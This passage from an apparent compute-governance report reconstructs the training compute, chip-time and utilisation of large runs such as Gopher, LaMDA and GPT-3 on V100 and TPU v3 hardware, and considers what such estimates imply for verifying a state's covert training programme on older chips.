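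*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) introduced DALL-E, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. OpenAI trained it on 1,024 V100s with 16 GB of memory each. The run had 430,000 steps of 1,024 images, and each image with its caption came to 1,280 tokens, so the model processed about 5.6 × 10^11 tokens. For a model with 12 billion parameters, that works out to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take the cluster about 12 days at 30% utilisation.

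OpenAI reported that the hardest part of the DALL-E project was getting the model to train in 16-bit numbers once it passed a billion parameters. A single loss-scaling constant for the whole model was not enough for the deeper layers, so OpenAI scaled the gradients separately for each block. A state using stockpiled V100s would have the same problem, although the remedies are now public. A state making its own chips could avoid it by designing them to support bf16, as Google did.

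### Gopher by both formulas

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) is the fullest account of a very large run on chips of this class. DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 TPU v3 chips for 920 hours in November and December 2020, at a Google data centre in Georgia. DeepMind disclosed enough to apply both formulas.

Starting from the model:

6 × 280 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

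Starting from the hardware:

4,096 chips × 920 hours × 3,600 seconds × 123 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.67 × 10^24 FLOP at peak

Dividing one by the other gives a utilisation of 30%. Someone who knew only the hardware and assumed the usual 30 to 50% utilisation would have estimated between 5.0 and 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

DeepMind's own total of 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP is higher than the first formula gives because it includes work that the chips did twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and the chips didn't have enough memory to store them all. Gopher's engineers therefore used *rematerialisation*, in which the chips discarded some of these results and recalculated them when needed. This added roughly one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token on top of the usual 6, which is the 33% increase that DeepMind reports. Gopher's utilisation was 38% with the repeated work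 included.

Adding a third to 5.0 × 10^23 gives 6.7 × 10^23, which is still above DeepMind's total. The most likely reason is that some parameters need less computation than the shortcut assumes. Gopher has 80 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, and its main matrices hold about 258 billion parameters. Most of the other 22 billion encode how far apart two tokens are, and the chips can apply those once per batch instead of once per token. Counting only the 258 billion, adding about 2% for comparing tokens with one another, and then adding a third gives 6.3 × 10^23, which matches DeepMind's total. The match may be partly luck, because DeepMind's totals for three smaller models in the Gopher family equal the shortcut's result without these adjustments.

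Other papers give lower totals for the same run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a later DeepMind paper, puts Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10^23. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10^23, which is the shortcut applied to 325 billion tokens, not the 300 billion that DeepMind reported. Most of the gap between 6.3 × 10^23 and 5.76 × 10^23 probably comes from a difference in definition. DeepMind's first figure counts the operations the chips performed, including repeated ones, while the later figures are closer to what the mathematics of training requires. The lower figures are better for comparing models, but the higher one is better for judging whether a given cluster could do the job, because the repeated operations also took chip time.

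DeepMind also published how the chips divided their time:

| Activity | Share of chip time |
|---|---|
| Main matrix multiplications | 51% |
| Rematerialisation | 17% |
| Pipelining between groups of chips | 9% |
| Attention (comparing tokens with one another) | 8% |
| Exchanging data within the model | 7% |
| Updating the parameters | 3% |
| Other | 5% |

The chips lost more time to a shortage of memory than to the network. DeepMind called rematerialisation, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, an "immense tax" and expected large efficiency gains from chips with more memory. Training had to store 2.5 terabytes of parameters and their running averages. Each TPU chip had two cores with 16 gigabytes each, so this took at least 80 chips. A builder making new 14nm-class chips would therefore gain from attaching more HBM to each one, if it could obtain the HBM.

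Communication added relatively little overhead for a model spread over 4,096 chips. Dividing the work across a pod, Google's name for one grid of 1,024 directly linked chips, added only about 10%. Between the four pods DeepMind used *pipelining*, in which each pod holds different layers of the model and passes its results to the next. This needs much less traffic, and DeepMind recommends it for ordinary networks. Larger batches also reduced the overhead of pipelining. The time breakdown is for batches of 6 million tokens. At 3 million, which DeepMind used at the start of the run, pipelining and parameter updates took about twice the share of the time.

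Gopher's 4,096 chips had a combined 16-bit peak rate equal to that of about 500 H100s. Each Gopher chip drew an estimated 283 watts, and all of them together drew about 1.25 megawatts including the data centre's overhead, roughly as much as a thousand American homes. An inspector looking for unusual electricity demand would probably not notice a site of that size.

### Why LaMDA ranks below Gopher

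Some published figures would give LaMDA, Google's conversational model, about as much training compute as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues list it with 137 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, which makes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP by the shortcut of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Emergent Abilities* lists 674 billion tokens and 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP.

Neither total is consistent with the hardware. Google reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that pre-training the model took 1,024 TPU v3 chips about 58 days. At peak, those chips could do 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The lower total would have required 88% utilisation and the higher one 100%, which no large run achieves.

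Google reported a utilisation of 56.5% for LaMDA, which gives about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or some 430 billion tokens. The token counts in later papers are probably wrong, or include text that the full-sized model never saw. Even 56.5% is high compared with Gopher's 38%. LaMDA was half Gopher's size and fitted inside a single pod, so it needed no pipelining between pods and may have needed less rematerialisation.

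LaMDA also shows the value of checking one formula against the other, because relying on the token count alone would overestimate the run's compute by more than half. An inspector with a state's declared token count and its chip-hours could run the same check, and a large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

### Whether a larger run exists

Gopher is the largest documented training run done entirely on 16nm or 12nm chips. Even the lowest estimate of its compute, 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, is 60% higher than GPT-3's. Among the uncertain cases, AlphaStar could come closest, but its upper estimate is well below Gopher's.

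Larger runs soon followed on newer hardware. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (2021), a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 270 billion tokens, took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP on 7nm A100s. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the 7nm TPU v4. DeepMind trained Chinchilla (2022), which had the same compute budget as Gopher, on both TPU v3 and v4, so it does not count as a run on 16nm chips alone.

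An undisclosed run could have been larger than Gopher. OpenAI published no chip counts for the language models it released between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and it may have trained some of them on V100s. Google had many TPU v3 pods and did not describe everything it trained on them. Public supercomputers were also large enough for such a run. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s, which at 30% utilisation could do about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, four times Gopher's total.

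A run ten times Gopher's size seems unlikely. It would have taken about 41,000 TPU v3 chips for the same 38 days, at a time when Google and Nvidia were already replacing their 16nm and 12nm chips with 7nm ones that did more work for the same electricity. Very large runs on the older chips were practical only from about 2019 to 2022, and anyone with the money for one late in that period had good reason to buy newer chips.

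### V100s after better chips existed

Some developers kept using V100s well after the A100 arrived in 2020. Meta trained ESM-2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins from their sequences, on 512 V100s, a cluster equal to about 65 H100s. The 15-billion-parameter version took about 60 days. At 30% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total.

Together, an AI company, led the RedPajama-INCITE project, which trained openly available language models in 2023 on 3,072 of Summit's V100s (512 servers, or about a ninth of the machine). The largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The project aimed to reproduce the recipe behind Meta's LLaMA, which was only a few months old. A recipe developed on 7nm chips therefore soon worked on chips from 2017, at least for a model of this size.

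The developers of these two models used the old chips available to them, which puts them closer to a constrained state's position than Google was in 2020. However, neither cluster was improvised. Nvidia had designed the V100 for this sort of work, the software had been improving for five years, and IBM and Nvidia had built Summit with fast links between its servers. A state that made its own 12nm chips would have to write much of its software itself.

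### What the published totals leave out

Laboratories rarely publish papers on failed runs or report the compute they use for experiments. OpenAI's account of OpenAI Five gives unusual detail on both, which allows a rough estimate of how much compute published figures can leave out.

The 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the GPUs that trained the network, which Berner and colleagues put at about 30% of the cost of the run. Another 30% went on GPUs that ran the network during games, 30% on the processors that simulated the games, and 10% on everything else. The whole run therefore cost more than three times as much as the part included in the published compute total. That total also leaves out small studies and false starts. The run lasted about ten months but included only 180 days of training, because the team repeatedly had to restart it or go back to an earlier version.

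An error in the other direction is just as large. The game's rules and the team's code kept changing during those ten months, and the team used a method it called "surgery" more than twenty times to carry the partly trained network over to a new version. Rerun, an agent trained with the final code and settings, beat the original in over 98% of games with about a fifth of the compute (150 petaflop/s-days instead of 770). A state that started today would be closer to Rerun's position because it could copy published designs and settings, but only for work that others have already done and described.

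Gopher's reported total also leaves out some compute. DeepMind described it as a lower bound that excludes development work and *pre-emption*, when a data centre takes machines away from one job to give them to another. It published the compute for testing Gopher, about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the training compute. Development is the bigger unknown. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is usually feasible to train a model of this size only once, so a laboratory has to choose the settings beforehand from many smaller runs. They trained over 400 models to work out how large a model should be for a given compute budget, and no single model's total includes those runs.

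Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, for 100 times as long as the run they describe, and that they did not repeat that longer training. Laboratories often publish the run that makes their point most neatly, and may have done larger ones.

The laboratories in the table also chose these chips when they were the best available and moved on as soon as they could. None was trying to find the most that a 16nm or 12nm cluster could do. Google trained Gopher on 4,096 chips for 38 days, but the same cluster could have run for longer, and OpenAI Five had already trained for 180 days. So 6 × 10^23 FLOP is better read as a lower bound on what such hardware can do.

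The published runs are good evidence that chips of this class can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, at least at organisations like Google. DeepMind had reliable chips from an experienced manufacturer, a network designed for them, engineers who had used both for years, and spare machines for when something broke. The runs are much weaker evidence of how many attempts a less experienced team would need, because the teams that gave up did not publish.

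## GPT-3: reconstructing a run from partial disclosure

DeepMind published enough about Gopher for an outsider to check the run with both formulas. For GPT-3, OpenAI reported the size of the model, the amount of text and the total compute, but not the number of chips or the number of days. Other people have since guessed those two numbers, and some of their guesses are now repeated as if OpenAI had reported them.

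### What OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and that OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, using 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (3,640 petaflop/s-days). The paper gives few hardware details beyond stating that the models trained on V100s "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft".

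GPT-3 is far too big for one V100. Its parameters take up 700 GB as 32-bit numbers, and training also needs running averages for each of them. At the 9 bytes or so per parameter that DeepMind needed for Gopher, GPT-3 would fill about 100 V100s with 16 GB each, before the chips stored any intermediate results. OpenAI therefore put different layers on different chips and also had several chips share each matrix multiplication. Brown and colleagues say they chose this layout to keep traffic between servers low.

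Microsoft announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI at its Build conference on 19 May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 paper. It described a single system with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and 400 gigabits per second of network connectivity for each GPU server. That is 50 gigabytes per second for a whole server, while a single V100 can send 150 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in the same server, so OpenAI had good reason to limit traffic between servers.

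Microsoft's announcement of the supercomputer named neither GPT-3 nor the type of GPU. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers* (2020) said that OpenAI had not made clear how it would use the machine. The Register (2020) learned from industry sources that the GPUs were V100s.

Microsoft connected the machine to GPT-3 in September 2020, when its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that GPT-3 "is trained on Azure's AI supercomputer" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business) in a post announcing an exclusive licence to the model (Microsoft, 2020). Microsoft also wrote on its Azure blog that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 "using this supercomputer". *Microsoft supercomputers*, a web page that collects the company's public statements, quotes Scott at the 2024 Build conference calling the machine "the supercomputing environment that trained GPT-3". The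 page also includes a timeline from Mark Russinovich, another Microsoft executive, that lists 10,000 V100s.

Microsoft has confirmed that GPT-3 trained on this machine, which had 10,000 V100s. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have published how many of those chips the run used, or for how long. The only hint about the number is that "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes training on "part of" a cluster, which could mean 900 chips or 9,000.

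OpenAI disclosed a little more in private. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates the electricity used to train several large models. Most of the group worked at Google and could measure its models directly, but for GPT-3 they asked OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told them that a V100 ran the model at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s and drew 330 watts, including its share of the server, and that the data centre used another 10% on top. He apparently did not give them a chip count, because they took theirs from an Nvidia press release that suggested 10,000. They explain that the count doesn't affect the energy total, since two weeks on 10,000 GPUs uses the same electricity as 20 weeks on 1,000.

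Later work has treated the 10,000 figure as fact. For example, *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a survey of neural networks in astronomy, states that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s and cites Brown and colleagues, who give no such number. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) is more careful and leaves GPT-3's chip count blank in its table of large models, which lists 4,096 chips for Gopher and 6,144 for PaLM.

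### The compute total

The total is the easiest part of the record to check:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives the unrounded parameter count. Its researchers, from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, ran models of GPT-3's design on the newer A100. The result agrees with OpenAI's total to three digits, so OpenAI almost certainly calculated its total with the same rule instead of measuring what the chips did.

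The chips may have done more computation than that. Narayanan and colleagues assume that models of GPT-3's size need rematerialisation (repeating some computation to save memory), as Gopher did, so they count 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. That would put GPT-3's training at 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not made clear whether its chips repeated any computation, but with about 16 GB of memory each, they probably did.

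An estimate of how long a given cluster would take has to account for any repeated operations, either by adding them to the total operation count or by assuming a lower rate per chip.

### Estimates of the chip-time

Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. Several groups have estimated it for GPT-3, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different speeds for a V100.

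*Carbontracker* (2020), which presents a tool for tracking training's energy use, assumes that each GPU runs at 130 trillion FLOP/s, the peak rate of the fastest version of the V100. At that speed, about 310 GPUs would train GPT-3 in 90 days. This is a very loose lower bound on chip-time because it assumes perfect utilisation.

The most quoted estimate comes from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, assumed 28 trillion FLOP/s, which gives 355 years on one V100 and a bill of $4.6 million at Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour. Li calls the 28 trillion "theoretical", but it is well below the chip's peak of 112 trillion with tensor cores. It is twice the 32-bit peak of a slightly slower version of the card. Li left out the tensor cores' full speedup because it is eightfold over 32-bit training in theory, but by Li's account real models got just under 2 times,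 or up to 4 times for some language models. The 28 trillion is therefore a guess at what the chip would deliver, and it turned out to be a good one.

Narayanan and colleagues mention in their introduction that GPT-3 would take about 288 years on a single V100. They use the number to show why training has to be spread over many chips, and they don't derive it. The rate it implies is easy to recover:

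288 years ≈ 9.1 × 10^9 seconds

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 9.1 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 35 trillion FLOP/s

That is about 28% of the V100's peak of 125 trillion.

| Estimate | Rate per V100 (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of 125 trillion peak | Years on one V100 | Days on 10,000 | Days on 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker* | 130 | 104% | 77 | 2.8 | 27 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 35 (implied) | 28% | 288 | 10.5 | 103 |
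| Li | 28 | 22% | 355 | 13 | 127 |
| Patterson and colleagues, from OpenAI | 24.6 | 20% | 405 | 14.8 | 144 |

The last two columns divide the chip-time evenly among the chips and assume that adding chips doesn't reduce efficiency. By the 288-year estimate, GPT-3 would have taken about 10 days on the whole Microsoft machine, or about 100 days on 1,024 V100s. A real run on 10,000 chips would probably take longer than 10 days, because it would spend more of its time moving data between servers and more chips would fail.

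The rate that OpenAI gave to Patterson and colleagues deserves the most weight, since it is the only one from people who ran the model. But it was published second-hand, and it isn't clear whether it is an average over the whole run or the rate when the whole cluster was working. The real chip-time was longer than 405 years if the rate leaves out crashes and restarts, and up to a third longer again if it counts repeated operations.

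The 288-year figure may describe a better-tuned cluster than OpenAI's. If Narayanan and colleagues counted 8 FLOP per parameter per token, as they do elsewhere in the paper, their V100 would be performing about 46 trillion FLOP/s, or 37% of peak. That is close to the 36% they give for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training software, on V100s. This is speculation, because the paper doesn't explain the 288-year figure. The rate of 35 trillion FLOP/s is safe to combine with the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because that rate already accounts for the repeated work. Combining 46 trillion FLOP/s with 6 FLOP would underestimate the training time by a quarter.

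The estimates of GPT-3's utilisation, other than *Carbontracker*'s, range from 20 to 28%. Epoch AI's typical range for large runs is 30 to 50%, so an analyst who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run, and assumed typical utilisation, would have overestimated GPT-3's compute.

These estimates agree to within a factor of 1.4, which is good by the standards of the field, and this is mainly because OpenAI published a FLOP total. Outsiders have done much worse without one. Patterson and colleagues found that a widely cited estimate of the emissions from Google's automated search for better network designs was 88 times too high. A factor of nearly 19 came from assuming that Google had tested its candidate designs at full size, when it had used a smaller model and smaller batches. The rest came from assuming less efficient chips than Google used and an average data centre. Google's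 paper contained the right information, but it was scattered over several sections.

### How few chips could have done it

The known dates put a rough lower limit on the number of chips. OpenAI's training text included web pages collected in 2019, and the paper appeared in May 2020. Russinovich dates the Microsoft machine to 2019, while Scott dates it to 2020. OpenAI also needed time to test the finished model on dozens of benchmarks, so the main run probably lasted no more than six months. At 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, finishing in that time would have required at least about 800 V100s.

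The size of the machine sets the upper limit on how many chips OpenAI used. Narayanan and colleagues write that it used "roughly 10,000 GPUs", and since they include people from Nvidia and Microsoft, they may have known. But they give no source and mention the figure only in passing, in an argument about batch size. OpenAI processed 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 text sequences, between updates to the model. Giving each chip its own sequences therefore works only up to about 1,500 chips, and a larger cluster has to split the model as well. OpenAI could have used 10,000 chips this way, but that doesn't show it did.

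A count in the low thousands of GPUs seems at least as likely as 10,000. OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT-3 on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, and it was also using Microsoft's machines for other research. The two companies haven't published enough for outsiders to narrow the range much further.

### The 34 days on 1,024 chips

One frequently repeated claim is that GPT-3 took 34 days to train on 1,024 GPUs. The figure comes from Narayanan and colleagues, but it describes different hardware. They measured 140 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 1,024 of the 7nm A100s and calculated how long 300 billion tokens would take at that speed:

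8 × 175 billion × 300 billion ÷ (1,024 × 140 trillion FLOP/s) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 34 days

The same paper contains the 288-year figure for the V100, which is probably how the two got mixed up. A cluster of 1,024 V100s could not have matched the 34 days. Each chip would have had to sustain 140 trillion FLOP/s, above its peak of 125 trillion, or 104 trillion (84% of peak) even with no repeated work. The paper's 288-year estimate implies that the cluster would need about three times as long.

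OpenAI also never did the 34-day run. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that time by measuring the training speed of a model of GPT-3's size and extrapolating. Anyone who treated the 34 days as a measured V100 result would overestimate the speed of a covert 12nm cluster by a factor of three.

### Costs beyond the final run

The 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP covers only the largest model. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to test whether performance would keep improving smoothly as models grew. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens. The seven smaller models have about 25 billion parameters in total, so they took another 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14% more than the main run alone. That is about as much compute as Google used for the whole of T5. They also trained six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, which took almost no compute.

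A mistake in preparing the data shows more about what the run cost OpenAI. The training text came mostly from the web, and some of it contained questions and answers from the tests OpenAI planned to use on the finished model. OpenAI wrote a filter to remove these overlaps, but a bug made it miss some, and "due to the cost of training it was not feasible to retrain the model". OpenAI instead checked how much the leaked material had affected the test scores and found little effect on most of them.

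The remark that retraining was infeasible because of its cost is surprising if the run took 10 to 15 days on a machine that Microsoft had built for OpenAI alone, since another two weeks would have been inconvenient but possible. It is less surprising if OpenAI used one or two thousand chips for several months. But "cost" could also mean the money, or the other research that would have had to wait, so the remark is weak evidence about the chip count. It better supports the earlier point that a laboratory usually gets one attempt at this scale.

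OpenAI, like most laboratories, did not publish the compute for its development work. Patterson and colleagues warn that nobody could verify such figures, but they cite one Google project in which exploration used about as much compute as the final training. That project was an automated search for image models and may be a poor guide to language models. If the ratio was similar for GPT-3, the whole project would have taken around 7 × 10^23 FLOP, including the smaller models.

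### What GPT-3 establishes about 12nm chips

GPT-3 is firm evidence that 12nm chips can train a dense language model with 175 billion parameters, using roughly 300 to 400 chip-years. It also shows that OpenAI did most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. The paper's main account of training doesn't give the number format, but OpenAI's chips averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, and a V100 cannot exceed 15.7 trillion in 32 bits.

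The electricity use is known fairly well, because it depends on total chip-time and not on how many chips OpenAI ran for how long. Patterson and colleagues put it at 1,287 megawatt-hours. Gopher used about 10% less electricity for 60% more compute, on chips made with the same class of process. Across the large language models they studied, Patterson and colleagues found that the TPU v3 did on average twice as much work per watt as the V100, although the V100's performance per watt is 1.5 times higher on its data sheet.

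The power an inspector might notice depends on the chip count. The run would have drawn about 3.6 megawatts for two weeks on 10,000 chips, or 0.36 megawatts, the load of a large supermarket, for nearly five months on 1,000 chips.

Without the chip count, it is also unclear what GPT-3 shows about a covert programme. If OpenAI used most of the machine's 10,000 V100s, then engineers could run nearly that many on a single model by early 2020, and a state with as many chips could hope to do the same. If OpenAI used about a thousand, GPT-3 shows that a much smaller stock is enough for a builder willing to wait longer, but it is no evidence that anyone could coordinate ten times as many. The largest published V100 count in the earlier table is 3,072, for a model with only 7 billion parameters.

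OpenAI has also not published how often the run crashed, how many chips failed, or how many times the run restarted from a checkpoint. A builder with less reliable chips would want those numbers most. Training speed per chip is easier to estimate, because other teams have published timings for similar models on V100s.

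## Measured throughput on V100 machines

Engineers at Nvidia, US national laboratories and MIT have timed training on V100 machines under conditions they chose. These tests are better evidence of utilisation than GPT-3's training run, because the engineers published the number of chips, the model, the links between servers and the speed. They don't always publish how they counted operations, which can change a result by a third.

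### Megatron-LM on 512 chips

Megatron-LM is Nvidia's software for training language models too large for one chip. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) started with a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single V100 of the fastest version. The chip sustained 39 trillion FLOP/s, by their estimate 30% of its peak.

They then trained models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, adding chips as the model grew so that each held about a billion parameters. A transformer layer has two main parts, and Megatron-LM splits each of them so that the chips communicate as little as possible:

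1. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by two large matrices in turn. Each chip takes some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications before it needs anything from the other chips. The chips then add up their partial results.
2. The attention part consists of independent units called heads. Each chip takes some of the heads, and the chips again add up their results at the end.

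Each layer therefore needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the largest test, 64 groups of eight V100s each held a copy of the 8.3-billion-parameter model. Each group trained on different text, and the groups averaged their corrections after every step.

The 512 chips sustained 15.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 29.5 × 10^12 per chip, about three quarters of the single-chip rate. Most of the loss came from splitting the model across chips, since one group of eight chips ran at 77% of perfect scaling and 64 groups ran at 74%. Splitting also works poorly when each chip has too little to do. Eight chips trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model only three times as fast as one chip.

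Shoeybi and colleagues did not publish the formula behind their FLOP/s figures, but they did publish training times, which give a check. The 8.3-billion-parameter model took 2.10 days to process 68,507 batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long:

6 × 8.3 billion parameters × 35.9 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

1.8 × 10^21 FLOP ÷ (512 chips × 181,000 seconds) ≈ 19 trillion FLOP/s per chip

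The same calculation for a 2.5-billion-parameter model on 128 chips gives about 21 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Both figures are well below 29.5 trillion. Part of the gap is probably due to rematerialisation, which Megatron-LM used after every layer to save memory. Counting that repeated work raises the 19 trillion to about 26 trillion. The rest may come from comparing a short benchmark with a run lasting days, since Shoeybi and colleagues describe 15.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the most they achieved.

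### A recurrent model on 128 chips

Nvidia had published an earlier language-model test, before transformers became standard. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network that read text one character at a time on 40 gigabytes of Amazon product reviews. They made three passes through the reviews in about four hours on 128 V100s, whereas earlier researchers had needed a month for one pass.

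One training step took 0.81 seconds on one chip and 0.91 seconds on 128, with each chip doing the same amount of work. The reported overall speedup was 109 times. Without InfiniBand, the fast network between the servers, the speedup fell to 93 times. A larger model scaled better, at 121 times, because each chip spent longer computing between data exchanges.

Puri and colleagues gave no FLOP/s figure, but the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter applies, because the network uses each weight once per character. The model had about 90 million parameters, and each chip processed 65,536 characters per step:

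6 × 90 million × 65,536 ÷ 0.91 seconds ≈ 39 trillion FLOP/s

That is 31% of peak, for a model small enough that every chip held all of it.

The test also shows that learning doesn't always speed up as much as throughput. Training took 23.7 hours on 8 chips, or 190 chip-hours. On 128 chips it took 3.5 hours but 448 chip-hours, and the model was slightly worse at predicting text. The 128 chips processed 32,768 sequences between updates instead of 2,048, and the model learned less from each one. Puri and colleagues suspected that their dataset was too small for such large batches. Modern language models train on far more text, so the penalty should be smaller, but a builder with many slow chips has more reason to use large batches than one with a few fast chips.

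### The climate run on Summit

The largest V100 test was of an image model. Kurth, Luehr and colleagues (2018), in *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, used nearly all of the Summit supercomputer to train a network that finds tropical cyclones and bands of intense moisture in simulated weather maps. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge, NVIDIA Team Breaks Exaop Barrier With Deep Learning* (2018) called it the fastest deep-learning algorithm reported up to then. The network ran on 27,360 V100s and sustained 999 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic:

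999 × 10^15 ÷ 27,360 ≈ 36.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip

This rate is 29% of the V100's peak and close to the 35 trillion operations per second implied by the estimate that GPT-3 would take 288 years to train on one V100. The match is probably partly luck, since one network analyses images and the other text, but it makes a much higher rate for GPT-3 less likely.

Kurth and colleagues also ran the network in 32-bit numbers and sustained 11.9 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 76% of the V100's 32-bit peak. Switching to 16 bits made the network about three times as fast, although the chip's 16-bit peak is eight times its 32-bit peak. The gain is smaller because the rest of the chip can't keep up with the tensor cores. Puri and colleagues found the same threefold gain, and a further 1.4 times from the larger batches that 16-bit numbers left room for.

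A related network on 5,300 P100s sustained only 4 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about a fifth of the P100's 16-bit peak.

The climate run needed a lot of engineering to get data to the chips fast enough. Each V100 could consume 189 megabytes of images a second when training the related network, so the whole machine would have needed 5.2 terabytes a second. Summit's shared file system could supply 2.5 terabytes a second, according to *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019). Kurth and colleagues therefore copied part of the dataset to fast storage in each server before the run. Training on text mostly avoids this problem, because a V100 running at 30 trillion FLOP/s processes only about 29 tokens a second, or roughly 100 bytes, when training a model of GPT-3's size.

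Coordination was a harder problem, and a large language-model cluster would face it too. The software used one process to signal all the others when to combine their results, and at full scale it would have had to handle millions of messages a second. Kurth and colleagues arranged the processes in a tree, which cut the load to thousands of messages a second. A new builder could copy this fix and most of the other methods in these tests, because the engineers published them.

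### Why a V100 runs far below its peak

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications*, studied a benchmark version of the climate network on a single V100. They used the *roofline model*, which limits a chip's speed by its arithmetic units or its memory, whichever is slower:

sustained rate ≤ the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte moved)

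To reach its 16-bit peak, a V100 has to do about 139 FLOP for every byte it moves, compared with about 17 for its 32-bit peak.

Multiplying large matrices passes this test. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2 billion FLOP, and the chip moves about 6 million bytes to read them and write the answer, or 333 FLOP per byte. Adding two lists of numbers fails because the chip moves 6 bytes for each FLOP, so memory limits a V100 to about 0.15 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of its peak.

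Training includes both kinds of work. The step that updates the model's parameters, for example, reads several stored numbers for each parameter and does little arithmetic with them. Yang and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limited this entire step in one version of their benchmark.

Tensor cores only do matrix multiplications, so other operations, such as normalising values or applying the functions between layers, run slowly on the ordinary cores. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the tensor cores reached 104 trillion FLOP/s on very large matrices, 97% of the maximum at those chips' clock speed. The ordinary cores reached 29 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 15 trillion with 32-bit numbers. Some work also has to stay in 32 bits, such as the final calculation of the model's error in Puri and colleagues' network.

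A small share of slow operations lowers average throughput a lot. In one version of the benchmark, the program that took the most time in the backward pass did not use the tensor cores and ran at about 1 trillion FLOP/s. If 2% of a model's operations ran at that speed and the other 98% ran at 104 trillion FLOP/s, the average would be about 34 trillion. Yang and colleagues also found that 40 to 50% of the programs launched on the chip did no arithmetic and only converted numbers between formats or rearranged them in memory.

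Waiting for the network adds to these losses. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) gives Summit's peak bandwidth as 50 gigabytes a second between chips in one server and 23 between servers. Six V100s share the link between servers, so each gets about 4 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 from its own memory.

Tests that limited the chips' power give the clearest sign that they spend much of their time waiting. Frey, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Resource Usage for Efficient Distributed Deep Learning*, ran more than 3,400 training experiments on an MIT supercomputer. Lowering the V100's power limit from 250 to 200 watts hardly slowed training and saved at least 10% of the energy. At 100 watts, training slowed substantially.

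Frey and colleagues also recorded the chips' own utilisation readings, which for BERT were almost 100% at every cluster size. These readings mostly show whether a chip has something to run, not how much of its arithmetic hardware is working. An inspector who took such logs at face value could overestimate a cluster's training compute by a factor of three or more.

### The step to 7nm

The best comparison with the next generation comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who trained models of 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters on up to 3,072 of Nvidia's 7nm A100s. Each chip sustained 135 to 163 trillion FLOP/s, or 43 to 52% of its peak of 312 trillion. Utilisation was highest for the largest models, because tensor cores multiply larger matrices more efficiently.

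These rates count the computation repeated for rematerialisation. Without it, their 140 trillion FLOP/s for a model of GPT-3's size falls to 105 trillion. That is three times the 35 trillion implied by their own V100 estimate and a little over four times the rate OpenAI gave for GPT-3.

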